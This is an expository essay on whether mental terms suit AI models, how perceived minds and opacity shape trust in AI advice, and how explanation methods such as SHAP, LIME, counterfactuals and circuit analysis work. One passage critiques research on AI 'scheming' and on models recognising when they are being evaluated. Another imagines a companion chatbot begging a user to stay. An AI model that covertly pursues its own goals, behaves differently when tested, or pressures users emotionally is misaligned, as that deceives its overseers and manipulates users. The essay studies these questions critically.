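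Attributing feelings to a model is harder to justify than attributing beliefs to it. Shevlin calls a mental concept "shallow" if it depends mainly on what a system does, and "deep" if it also depends on how the system does it. His example of a deep concept is mental imagery. Some people report that they can't picture things, yet they can solve puzzles about rotated objects. We say they solve the puzzles without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. Shevlin places belief towards the shallow end, and nausea, pain and emotion towards the deep end, where the wrong mechanism can rule out a state however convincing the behaviour is.

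Correctly predicting a model's behavior can't show whether it experiences anything. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that she is leaving, thinks "it will be sad", and correctly predicts that it will beg her to stay. A model trained on human farewells would probably produce the same words whether or not it felt anything, so her correct prediction fits both possibilities equally well. A model's own statements about its feelings can't show this either, for the same reason. Finding a representation of sadness inside the model wouldn't be enough, because a system needs one to write about sad characters. Shevlin sets consciousness aside partly for this reason, and his case for minimal agents would hold even if models felt nothing.

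### What people mean by the words

A developer who says "the model thinks this patient is low-risk" may mean that the model literally has a belief. She may also mean that it is in some computational state that makes the phrase apt, or she may be playing along with a fiction, or adopting a working assumption without any view on whether it is true. "Attributing" a belief to a model can mean either saying that it has one or being convinced that it does. The difference matters because people can speak non-literally but can't believe something non-literally, so only someone who is convinced can be wrong about the model's mind.

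Researchers who explain AI systems also use mental language. *Mindful Explanations* (Hindennach, Shi and colleagues, 2023) analysed sentences from 3,533 papers on explainable AI published up to April 2020. It found three main kinds of mental language: words with an established technical meaning, such as "learn" and "predict"; phrases that suggest awareness and have no agreed definition, such as "the model considers"; and phrases that suggest agency, such as "the model made a decision". The study did not measure what researchers believe about the models, and its sample predates today's chatbots.

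The team then gave 199 people a story about an AI model that manages potato fields and chooses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In one version the model "can make decisions" and "considers" the pollution. In another it performs calculations, and the information about pollution influences its output. Readers of the mental version were more likely to rate the model as aware of the harm. When participants learned that the human experts had known about the side effects, those who had read the technical version or no explanation held the model less responsible than before, but readers of the mental version did not. However, "the model considers this" is close to a direct statement that the model took the harm into account, so some participants may have believed what they read.

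### Restricting mental terms, and the cost

That experiment supports restricting mental terms where responsibility is at stake. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and reserve "decide" for people and institutions. Writing in a law that an AI system decides who gets a benefit obscures who set the threshold. Mental verbs also work poorly in specifications. A contract for software that can "see an apple" is less useful than one that specifies the image conditions and the error rate the buyer will accept.

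*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't share, for inferring intentions from behaviour too quickly. One study showed models transcripts, asked whether each came from an evaluation, and concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. But a model that can identify evaluation transcripts when asked won't necessarily notice, unprompted, that it is being tested itself. What a model does while playing a role is also weak evidence of what it would do otherwise.

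The argument against banning mental terms altogether is that researchers need them to ask some questions. Deception means *knowingly* misleading someone, as Smolin and Wilder point out, so a researcher who can't say what a model believes can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a 2024 essay, goes further and calls mental terms practically indispensable for evaluating language models. One reader replied that people also say a thermostat "wants" to keep a room warm, without expecting it to plan ahead. The word is useful there because people already know which of its usual implications don't apply to a thermostat. They often don't know this about language models, and another reader noted that the models still had "shocking gaps" where predictions based on mental terms failed.

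Mental terms are easiest to justify when the speaker can say what they predict. For example, an engineer who says a model "wants to please" should be able to predict that it will give in to a user who hopes for agreement but keep its position with one who asks for correction. If it gives in to both, she should drop the phrase. A law or contract need only describe the behaviour and name whoever is responsible for it.

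## How opacity and perceived minds change trust

Opacity could change people's trust in a learned model in two ways. Users who don't know how the model works may see a mind in it, which may then raise or lower their trust. Not understanding the model may also affect trust directly, because it leaves some people impressed and others uneasy.

### Taking advice from ChatGPT

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT take more of its advice. In July and August 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers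 control its accuracy and format.

Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence, 12 for experience and about 22 for consciousness. On consciousness, 43% of participants gave the lowest possible rating.

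When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not switch more often (r = −0.10), but they did report trusting its advice more in general (r = 0.25) and slightly more on this task (r = 0.11). A survey alone would therefore have suggested that people who see ChatGPT as more conscious trust it more, but participants' decisions did not show this.

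Higher ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence went with more switching, and higher ratings of its experience went with less. The researchers predicted each person's rate of switching from both ratings at once. The coefficient for intelligence was 0.31, so among people who saw almost no experience in ChatGPT, those who rated its intelligence 25 points higher switched about 8 percentage points more often. The coefficient for experience was −1.04, but it isn't comparable because it describes people who saw almost no intelligence in ChatGPT, and it is imprecise (95% interval from −2.04 to −0.04). A further analysis of single decisions gave coefficients of nearly equal size, 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience.

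Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, and emotions as signs that a system may be volatile or biased. They add that emotions might count in a system's favour if the advice were about a relationship. The first suggestion makes the result less surprising, because someone can rate ChatGPT highly for "memory" and "knowing" and mean only that it stores a lot of facts. People can take advice from a system that seems competent without seeing a mind in it.

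The study also can't show that any of these perceptions changed anyone's behaviour, although the paper concludes that attributions of intelligence "enhanced trust". Past help from ChatGPT might lead people both to rate it as intelligent and to follow its advice. Participants' other habits matter too, since frequent users of companion apps such as Replika saw more consciousness in ChatGPT and took less of its advice, while frequent users of assistants such as Siri took more of it. Consciousness ratings rose with ratings of both intelligence and experience, so the near-zero link between consciousness ratings and switching may reflect two effects that cancel out.

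The p-value of 0.043 for the negative correlation with consciousness overstates the evidence, because the researchers checked the data repeatedly as the sample grew. They planned for 200 people, found the data inconclusive, and then registered a plan to add people in batches of 50. They would stop when a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured one hypothesis clearly enough, or when they had recruited 500 people. They reached 500 and excluded 90, mostly for failing to recall which option ChatGPT had just chosen. An ordinary p-value assumes a single look at the data, and each extra look raises the chance of a false positive.

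The Bayes factors indicate that the data were only about twice as likely under no correlation as under a correlation in either direction, but about 50 times as likely under no correlation as under a positive one. The study is therefore good evidence that people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT did not tend to take more of its advice on factual questions, and very weak evidence that they tended to take less.

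### Voices, names and a warm manner

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect by making a system seem more human and measuring how trust changes. For *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans send prewritten questions to a mock language model, such as whether to take the drug Topamax while already taking Tylenol. Some participants read the answers, and others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The system introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

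Participants who heard the voice found the system more humanlike and its answers more accurate. The system's use of "I" made its answers seem more accurate and less risky in only one of the contexts. The voice raised people's trust in the answers even though it added no information about whether the answers were correct.

The effect was small, however. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,485 of the same participants. The voice raised ratings of humanlikeness by at most about half a point on a scale that goes up to 25, and the paper reports no effect of the voice on how trustworthy people found the system overall. Its comparison of generations also shows that perceived humanness and trust do not always rise together. Participants aged 18 to 26 saw the system as less humanlike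 than average and those aged 58 to 77 saw it as more humanlike, but both groups rated its answers as less accurate than average.

Conversation might bring out stronger effects than ready-made questions. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat freely with versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a name and a human icon, wrote warmly and informally, asked follow-up questions and replied after varying delays. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and answered promptly in a neutral, factual tone. The most humanlike version scored about 0.4 points higher than the least humanlike on a five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike.

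The humanlike design did not reliably raise trust. The researchers measured trust with survey questions and with a trust game for real money, in which a player typically decides how much to give a partner who may return some of it. The effects differed between countries, and features that raised trust in some may lower it in others. According to the abstract, perceived humanness rose reliably in every country, but the most humanlike version had a significant effect on it in only three of the six (Brazil, Germany and the United States). The differences in trust may therefore partly reflect how well the design made the system seem human in each country.

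The humanlike version also had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was. In the country quiz, perceived intelligence was associated with taking advice. If that is the perception that matters, a name and a warm manner will do little for trust in a system's answers, because they don't change people's view of its abilities. This would also fit the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the companion video led people to see more emotion in language models but not to agree with a model more often.

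Humanlike cues sometimes raise trust. Cohn and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a human voice. Passengers can't easily check a car's decisions, and a calm voice may suggest that the car is aware of the road ahead and therefore competent.

Describing a system in human terms has an even less consistent effect on trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people which of two fictional products they would trust more, one described in human terms and the other in technical terms. Overall, participants showed no preference. In the first of the two main surveys, they chose the humanlike description 57% of the time when it used mental language, such as saying that a product knows or decides, but this modest lean came from only four products. The type of product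 mattered more, and participants often explained their choices by the stakes or by a preference for keeping humans involved.

An AI that seems to have a mind can also seem dangerous. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience had a greater effect than autonomy on how much mind people saw in the AI, but autonomy had a greater effect on how threatening AI seemed. Perceived threat isn't the same as distrust of an answer, since someone may fear what AI will do to society and still accept its figure for Germany's population. But the result makes it harder to assume that seeing more mind in a system leads to more trust.

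### Awe

Opacity can lead directly to trust, beginning with amazement. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. Most people they polled beforehand expected the opposite, and all 36 executives they asked at an insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

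The studies mostly found the opposite. Across 27 countries, people were more ready to adopt AI where AI skills were scarcer. The link weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers controlled for life expectancy, education and income. In the other six studies, participants took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions about how AI works, where companies use it, and good practice and regulation. The table shows how much willingness differed when test scores were one standard deviation higher, calculated from the published slopes.

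| Participants | Measure of willingness | Scale | Difference for a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 students | would use AI for written assignments | 1–5 | −0.2 |
| 401 online workers | use of AI tools in the past six months | 1–5 | −0.2 |
| 1,006 Americans | prefer AI to a human for five tasks | 1–7 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 online participants | general readiness to adopt AI | 1–7 | −0.1 |
| 1,099 online workers | prefer AI to a human for 26 tasks | 1–7 | −0.2 |
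| 1,006 consumers, "human" tasks | prefer AI to a human | 1–7 | −0.4 |
| 1,006 consumers, other tasks | prefer AI to a human | 1–7 | +0.2 |

The last two rows come from one study, in which each person rated one of two sets of ten tasks. The sets covered the same fields, but the tasks in one set seemed to depend more on qualities that people regard as distinctly human. For news reporting, that set included writing an opinionated editorial, while the other included checking facts and sources. People who knew less about AI were more willing to let it write the editorial and less willing to let it check the facts.

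Tully and colleagues explain this by saying that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical. Someone who knows little about AI may think that a system needs a sense of humour to predict which jokes people will find funny, and may be amazed that a machine has one, while someone who knows about pattern matching sees how the system could do it without one. In the study of 1,006 Americans, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of the 0.10-point difference in willingness per test question. In the next study, people with lower scores also reported more awe, such as getting goosebumps when thinking about AI.

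People with low knowledge scores rated AI as less capable than people with higher scores did, and they feared its effects on humanity more. When the researchers controlled for these views and fears, the link between low knowledge and willingness to use AI became stronger. Awe can apparently make people want to use a system they consider rather weak, which one would not expect from the findings on perceived intelligence and advice.

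Awe may not be entirely separate from perceived minds, since the explanation assumes that people who know less about AI credit it with human qualities. The researchers measured participants' sense of magic and awe, but not whether they thought AI had a sense of humour or feelings. They also measured knowledge of AI without changing it. One study controlled for general knowledge, interest in technology and desire for autonomy, but people who know little about AI may differ from others in ways that nobody measured, so teaching someone how AI works might not make her less willing to use it.

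### Reluctance to use what people can't follow

Other studies found that people are less willing to use an algorithm when they don't understand it. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) report that people were less willing to use algorithms than to consult doctors, partly because they felt, largely mistakenly, that they understood the doctors better.

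Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes an experiment that exposed the illusion by asking people for an explanation. People first rated how well they understood the way either a dermatologist or an algorithm examines scans for skin cancer. They then wrote down how they thought it was done and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell significantly for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm. People already knew they couldn't explain the algorithm's method, but they didn't realize they couldn't explain the dermatologist's until they tried.

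In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found the same pattern in courts, hiring and radiology. In each experiment, about half the participants had to explain the decision process before rating their understanding of it from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
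| Screening video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Ratings of algorithms also fell, so people had overestimated their understanding of both, but more so for humans. In hiring, a gap of 0.8 points remained after the explanations. That may be reasonable, since many people have been to a job interview and can guess some of what a recruiter looks for.

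Bonezzi and colleagues argue that the illusion of understanding another person's decision arises because people imagine how they would make it themselves and assume that the other person does it in much the same way. To test this, they told some people that it is easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend and told others it is very difficult. The first group claimed to understand a judge's assessments better than the second (4.64 against 3.76), but the two groups rated their understanding of an algorithm almost identically (3.96 and 3.99). The illusion of understanding a radiologist also shrank when people had to write about how they differed from the radiologist.

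A further experiment, in the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, linked felt understanding to trust. Three hundred people imagined failing the video screening for a job and rated how much they would trust the decision. Trust averaged 4.05 out of 7 for a recruiter and 2.88 for an algorithm. It averaged 3.63 for a recruiter when participants had first written about how they differed from the recruiter. In the researchers' statistical model, felt understanding accounted for 0.44 of the 1.17-point gap between recruiter and algorithm, so most of the gap had other causes. Even the part attributed to understanding is uncertain, because feeling similar to a recruiter might raise both understanding and trust.

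The same mechanism could connect the two routes. If people feel they understand other humans because they imagine themselves in the same position, someone who sees a chatbot as a person may feel she understands it too, and therefore trust it more. In the last of the studies by Waytz and colleagues, people felt slightly better able to understand and predict things they had just described in human terms. But nobody in that study used those things for advice, so the effect on trust is a guess.

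It is also easy to make people feel that they understand an algorithm. In the experiments by Cadario and colleagues, a brief description of how an algorithm compares a photograph of a mole with known cancers made people more willing to use one. When they advertised a real skin cancer app on Google, 6.4% of people who saw an ad saying that the app checks a mole's shape, size and colour clicked on it, compared with 3.3% for an ad without that description. The description does not indicate how many cancers the app misses. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better if they believed they could read an explanation of it, even when they never did.

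### Why not understanding attracts some people and deters others

The findings on awe and reluctance conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Tully and colleagues compared people who know more about AI with people who know less, while Bonezzi and colleagues compared humans with algorithms. In a hypothetical survey, people rate who should screen job applicants, from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely an AI), and the average is 3.2 among those who know little about AI and 2.6 among those who know a lot. Both groups prefer a human, so one study would correctly report aversion to algorithms. Another would correctly report that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it.

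The studies also used "understanding" to mean different things. A multiple-choice test measures what people know, while the question "Do you understand how an algorithm does this?" measures what they feel they know. Someone can do badly on the test and still feel that she understands, so low knowledge and a strong feeling of understanding could both raise willingness in the same person.

The task also matters, as the reversal between editorials and fact-checking shows. Comparing a mole with a library of photographs is probably closer to fact-checking. If so, we would expect people who know less about AI to be more reluctant to use it for this, which is roughly what the medical studies suggest. But the kind of task can't explain everything, because people still preferred a recruiter for screening job interviews, which seems to need human qualities.

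The stakes probably explain some of the rest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* groups the influences on reliance into how likely the model seems to be right, how likely people think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. A student who asks for a love poem loses little if it is bad, and can judge it before she hands it in. A patient may lose a great deal if a scan is misread, and can't see the mistake. Awe is enough reason for the student to try a system, but the patient's wish to know how the system decides may outweigh it.

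People do not always act as they say they would, and most of these experiments asked participants what they would prefer, how much they would trust a decision or how likely they would be to use a service. The clicks on the skin cancer advertisement were real behaviour, but clicking on an advertisement is very different from acting on a diagnosis. The country quiz found a link between perceived consciousness and trust only in what people said.

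### Comparing reliance with accuracy

Willingness to use a system is overtrust only when it exceeds what the system's reliability warrants, and the studies of awe didn't measure reliability. A student who knows little about AI and lets it write a first draft may be making a good choice. Cadario and colleagues note that medical AI often outperforms human providers. A patient who avoids such a system because she can't understand it trusts it too little, and awe might bring another patient closer to the right level of trust, though for a bad reason.

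The country quiz does allow a comparison with accuracy. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before they saw the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. The two disagreed on 38.6% of questions. With only two options, exactly one side is right in every disagreement, and because their overall accuracy was almost equal, each side must have been right about half the time:

(38.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 19.2 of every 100 questions on which the advice was right and the participant wrong

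(38.6 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 19.4 of every 100 questions on which the participant was right and the advice wrong

People who saw ChatGPT as more intelligent relied on it more, but this made almost no difference to average accuracy. Someone who always switched to its answer would have been right 62.5% of the time, and someone who never switched would have been right 62.7% of the time. The actual average after advice was 63.1%.

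It's hard to call this overtrust, even though participants followed advice that was no better than their own judgement. They thought the advice came from ChatGPT, and it was reasonable to expect ChatGPT to know more about populations than they did. However, they didn't adjust. People who happened to get more accurate advice were no more willing to take it, and participants switched about as often in the second half of the quiz as in the first. But they had little chance to learn, because the quiz was short and they weren't told which answers were correct.

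*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as accurate or that they had seen perform accurately. Most of this evidence comes from simple formats such as yes/no advice. A long conversation gives users more information about how competent a model is, but it also gives the model more opportunities to persuade them, and it isn't known which effect is stronger.

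*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) provides clearer evidence of overreliance. Participants had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so they must have abandoned some answers they knew or could have worked out. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less often, overrode it more often and gave more correct answers. The suggested explanation is that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people decide they know enough to respond. This effect would not require awe or a perceived mind, and payment reduced overreliance without teaching anyone how the AI worked.

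As in the annotation experiment with AI suggestions, a record of accepted errors doesn't show why people accepted them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) adds that people who quickly accept plausible answers may just be saving time. To attribute overreliance to opacity, researchers would have to vary what people know about a system and count the errors they accept.

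Trust may depend more on how easily people can judge an output than on whether they understand the system behind it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people translations next to the original texts, in a plain-text interface with no avatar or voice. Some translations were easy to read but left things out, while others kept more of the original. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful translations higher and saw the system that produced them as more intelligent, more of an agent and more trustworthy. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, the more faithful translations had no reliable advantage. Participants knew equally little about how the system worked in both cases, but their trust followed the quality of the translation only for the simple stories.

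## What explanation methods reveal about a model

A user who can't judge an output by looking at it may want to know how the model arrived at it. Explanation methods differ in what they need from the model and in which kinds of opacity they reduce. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it matches the process that produced the output. A clear and convincing explanation can be unfaithful, and the user usually can't tell.

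| Method | Takes in | Computes | Returns | Makes less opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | training data and a limit on the model's form | the best model within that limit | the whole rule | what the model learned |
| Feature attribution | one case and a model to rerun | how the output changes as features come and go | a number for each feature | which features mattered in that case |
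| Counterfactual explanation | one case and a different outcome | the smallest change that leads to that outcome | an altered case | what would have changed that output |
| Circuit analysis | weights and internal activity | which internal parts affect the output | a diagram of parts and links | the steps inside the model |

### Models built to be readable

A short points system like qSOFA needs no separate explanation. A nurse who adds up the three signs does the same calculation that triggers the warning, so her account of the score must match how it was produced. She may still not know why the designers set the blood pressure limit at 100, or whether the three signs contribute to deaths or merely accompany them.

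Some designs are only partly readable. A *concept bottleneck model* for chest X-rays, for example, would use a network to score concepts that people have named, such as fluid in the lungs, and then combine the scores with a simple formula. A doctor could follow the formula and correct a concept score that looked wrong. But she couldn't see how the network produced the score for fluid, which might depend on something else in the image.

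Nobody knows how to build a fully readable model that can do what a large language model does. For language models and many other networks, people have to look for explanations after training.

### Dividing a score among the features

Feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its share in the output. A popular method called SHAP uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For example, if a bank's network gives a loan applicant a score of 60, an engineer can rerun the network with some of her details left out to see how the score changes.

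| Details included | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor savings | 0 |
| Income only | 30 |
| Savings only | 10 |
| Both | 60 |

The amount income adds to the score depends on the order in which the engineer puts the details back. Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 (from 10 to 60) if it comes after savings, so its average contribution is 40. Savings add 10 if they come first and 30 if they come second, an average of 20. These averages add up to the full score of 60. Together, the two details add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, and Shapley's rule splits this bonus equally between them.

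A different network might simply add 40 points for income and 20 for savings. It would get the same attributions although it works differently, so the attributions don't identify the mechanism. If the applicant lost her savings, her score would fall to 30 under the original network but to 40 under the simple one. The attributions are 40 and 20 for any network that gives 0 when it has neither detail, 60 when it has both, and 20 more for income alone than for savings alone. One such network gives 20 for income alone and 0 for savings alone, while another gives 60 and 40.

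The attributions also depend on practical choices. A network needs a number for every input, so the engineer can't simply leave savings out. She has to substitute a value, such as zero or the average customer's savings, and her choice can change the attributions. The number of combinations also doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the attributions instead of calculating them exactly.

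Another method, LIME, makes altered copies of the case, gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. Suppose LIME gives almost no weight to the copy that lacks both income and savings. The formula that fits the other three rows of the table is:

score = 50 × (income included) + 30 × (savings included) − 20

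LIME would then report 50 and 30 where SHAP reports 40 and 20, and both results are arithmetically correct. LIME's numbers are what the applicant would lose if the engineer removed one detail and kept the other, while SHAP's are averages over both orders of removal. An applicant who saw only the numbers couldn't tell which of these they measured.

For the hypothetical hospital network, an attribution might show the doctor that the hour of the blood test accounted for a quarter of the 0.31 estimate. She would know which input to question, but not how the network combined it with the others.

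### The smallest change that would matter

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant, "With $4,000 more in savings, you would have got the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017. The software searches for the smallest change that leads to the desired outcome. It only needs to run the model, so the bank wouldn't have to disclose the weights.

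Counterfactuals can distinguish models that have the same Shapley attributions. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 35. Without her savings, the applicant would score 30 under the original network and be refused, but she would score 40 under the network that adds points and still get the loan. However, the original network has the same yes/no counterfactuals as a network that scores 60 for both details and 0 otherwise, because under either one the bank would refuse her if her income or savings were missing. Shapley attributions would distinguish these two networks, since they give each detail a share of 30 in the all-or-nothing network but not in the original.

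A counterfactual is easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered case and see the output. But it is much less complete than it sounds, because several changes may each be enough to change the output, and which one is smallest depends on how the software compares, say, $1,000 of savings with an extra year in the same job.

Changing a model's output doesn't necessarily change the thing the model predicts. Suppose a doctor enters a lower temperature and the estimated risk of death falls from 0.31 to 0.24. That doesn't mean a drug that lowers the fever would save the patient. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) argues that answers to "what if" questions can give causal information if they correspond to real interventions.

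### Testing explanations without an answer key

Researchers usually can't compare an explanation with the correct one, because if they knew how the network worked they wouldn't need the explanation. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. Researchers can instead check whether an explanation changes when it should.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's output. They compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks of the same design but with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs, so its map should look quite different from a map of what made a trained network answer "dog". Yet, as Schuster and Boge recount, several methods produced strikingly similar maps for both networks. A map that mostly traces the outlines in a picture would look sensible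 for either network, and a user who saw a dog neatly highlighted might think the network had recognised it for good reasons.

Schuster and Boge turn this kind of check into two general criteria. *Explanation method robustness* applies to one method at a time. If *z* is a case together with the model's output and *X*(*z*) is its explanation, the method should satisfy both of these:

- If the distance between *z*₁ and *z*₂ is below ε, the distance between *X*(*z*₁) and *X*(*z*₂) is below δ.
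- If the distance between *z*₁ and *z*₂ is above ε′, the distance between *X*(*z*₁) and *X*(*z*₂) is above δ′.

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases should get different ones. The same should hold for similar and different models, but the saliency maps failed this second requirement. Schuster and Boge also cite a failure in which adding a constant to the input data led several kinds of map to highlight the wrong things, even though the network's prediction stayed the same. In another of their examples, two radically different predictions had almost the same map.

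*Explanatory robustness* means that methods with the same goal agree about the same case and don't also agree about cases that differ. SHAP and LIME do badly by this standard, since some studies have found that they rarely agree.

The bank example is a reason for some caution about both criteria. SHAP and LIME may disagree partly because they address different questions, and Schuster and Boge require agreement only between methods that share a goal. Shapley's rule also gives identical explanations for two different networks, even when calculated correctly. Any summary will do this for some pairs of models, which is a good reason to use Schuster and Boge's looser version of the criterion, which requires only that matching explanations for different cases be improbable. The tolerances depend on the context, so a method could meet the criteria for one purpose but not for another.

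Schuster and Boge present the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy explanations, since several methods could share a blind spot and agree on a wrong answer. They leave the question of how closely passing the tests correlates with correct explanations to experiments on models whose workings researchers already know.

### Looking inside

Unlike attributions and counterfactuals, circuit analysis examines the inside of the model. It looks for the *circuit*, the set of internal parts and connections responsible for a particular behaviour. Single neurons are poor units for this analysis because each usually helps to represent many features.

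In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The substitute reproduces the work of the model's neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of how features influenced one another on the way to the answer, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

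In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also included a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento".

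This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because it shows that the features affect the original model's answer in the way the graph predicts. The researchers ran a similar test on a medical question about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't mention it. Suppressing them changed the suggestion to loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis represented in the graph. A doctor would find this explanation far more useful than a list of influential words.

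The method still leaves much of the model's computation unexplained. Where the substitute fails to match the original model, the researchers insert *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. The substitute also doesn't replace the attention layers, which move information between words. The researchers copy where the original model attended, so the graph doesn't explain why it attended there. The method worked well for about a quarter of prompts, and the published cases come from those.

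Labelling attribution graphs is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to have language models do it, tested so far on 15 graphs from a single model. If the method works more widely, it will save a lot of time, but the labels will come from another model that nobody fully understands.

### How much of the behaviour circuits account for

Researchers often judge a circuit by two measures, which *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines for the probability that a model gives to a particular word, in this case "eat":

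faithfulness = probability with only the circuit working ÷ probability in the full model

completeness = probability with the circuit switched off ÷ probability in the full model

Faithfulness measures how much of a model's behaviour a circuit reproduces on its own, and completeness measures how much remains when the circuit is removed, so a perfect circuit scores 1 and 0. A circuit of only 11 neurons scored 0.95 and 0.2. If the full model had given "eat" a probability of 60%, the 11 neurons alone would have given it 57%, and the rest of the model 12%. So the circuit almost reproduces the behaviour but isn't the only source of it. This was a single example from a language model designed to have interpretable neurons, so ordinary models are likely to be harder to interpret.

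For graphs like the one about Dallas, the corresponding measures are the shares of influence that pass through features and through error nodes. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a substitute for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights. It matched the original more closely than substitutes trained in other ways, and more of the influence in its graphs passed through features. But it did not explain about 27% of the variation in the outputs of the layers it imitates, and roughly 40% in the hardest middle layers.

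Even small gaps matter because losses compound from step to step. If a tenth of the influence goes through error nodes at each of five steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, avoids them. These measures track how much of the calculation the features carry, but people can understand that part only once someone has worked out what each feature represents.

Even a circuit that reproduces a behaviour may not be the model's general way of doing the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits for six tasks, such as addition and school science questions, in five language models. When they built circuits from large parts (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons), one discovery method gave consistent results within a task. Typically, 89% of the circuit for a single example consisted of parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's examples. But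 the circuits were not specific to their tasks, since switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off other tasks' circuits.

The pattern reversed when the circuits were made of single neurons. Switching off a task's own circuit did far more damage than switching off another task's, but only about 4% of an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. So the large parts were too coarse to isolate how a model adds, and the neurons in a circuit varied too much from one sum to the next to describe addition in general.

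Li and Subramani also compared two discovery methods, which failed Schuster and Boge's test of agreement. Of all the large parts that either method included in its circuit for a task, only 23% were in both circuits. By contrast, the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had 56% in common. A circuit diagram may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It scores small circuits on how well they reproduce the full model's behaviour, with 1 for a full match. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a circuit found on arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic but only 0.04 on a language task that involves working out who receives something in a sentence. This doesn't contradict Li and Subramani's finding, because two tasks can share parts whose removal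 damages both, while each also needs parts of its own.

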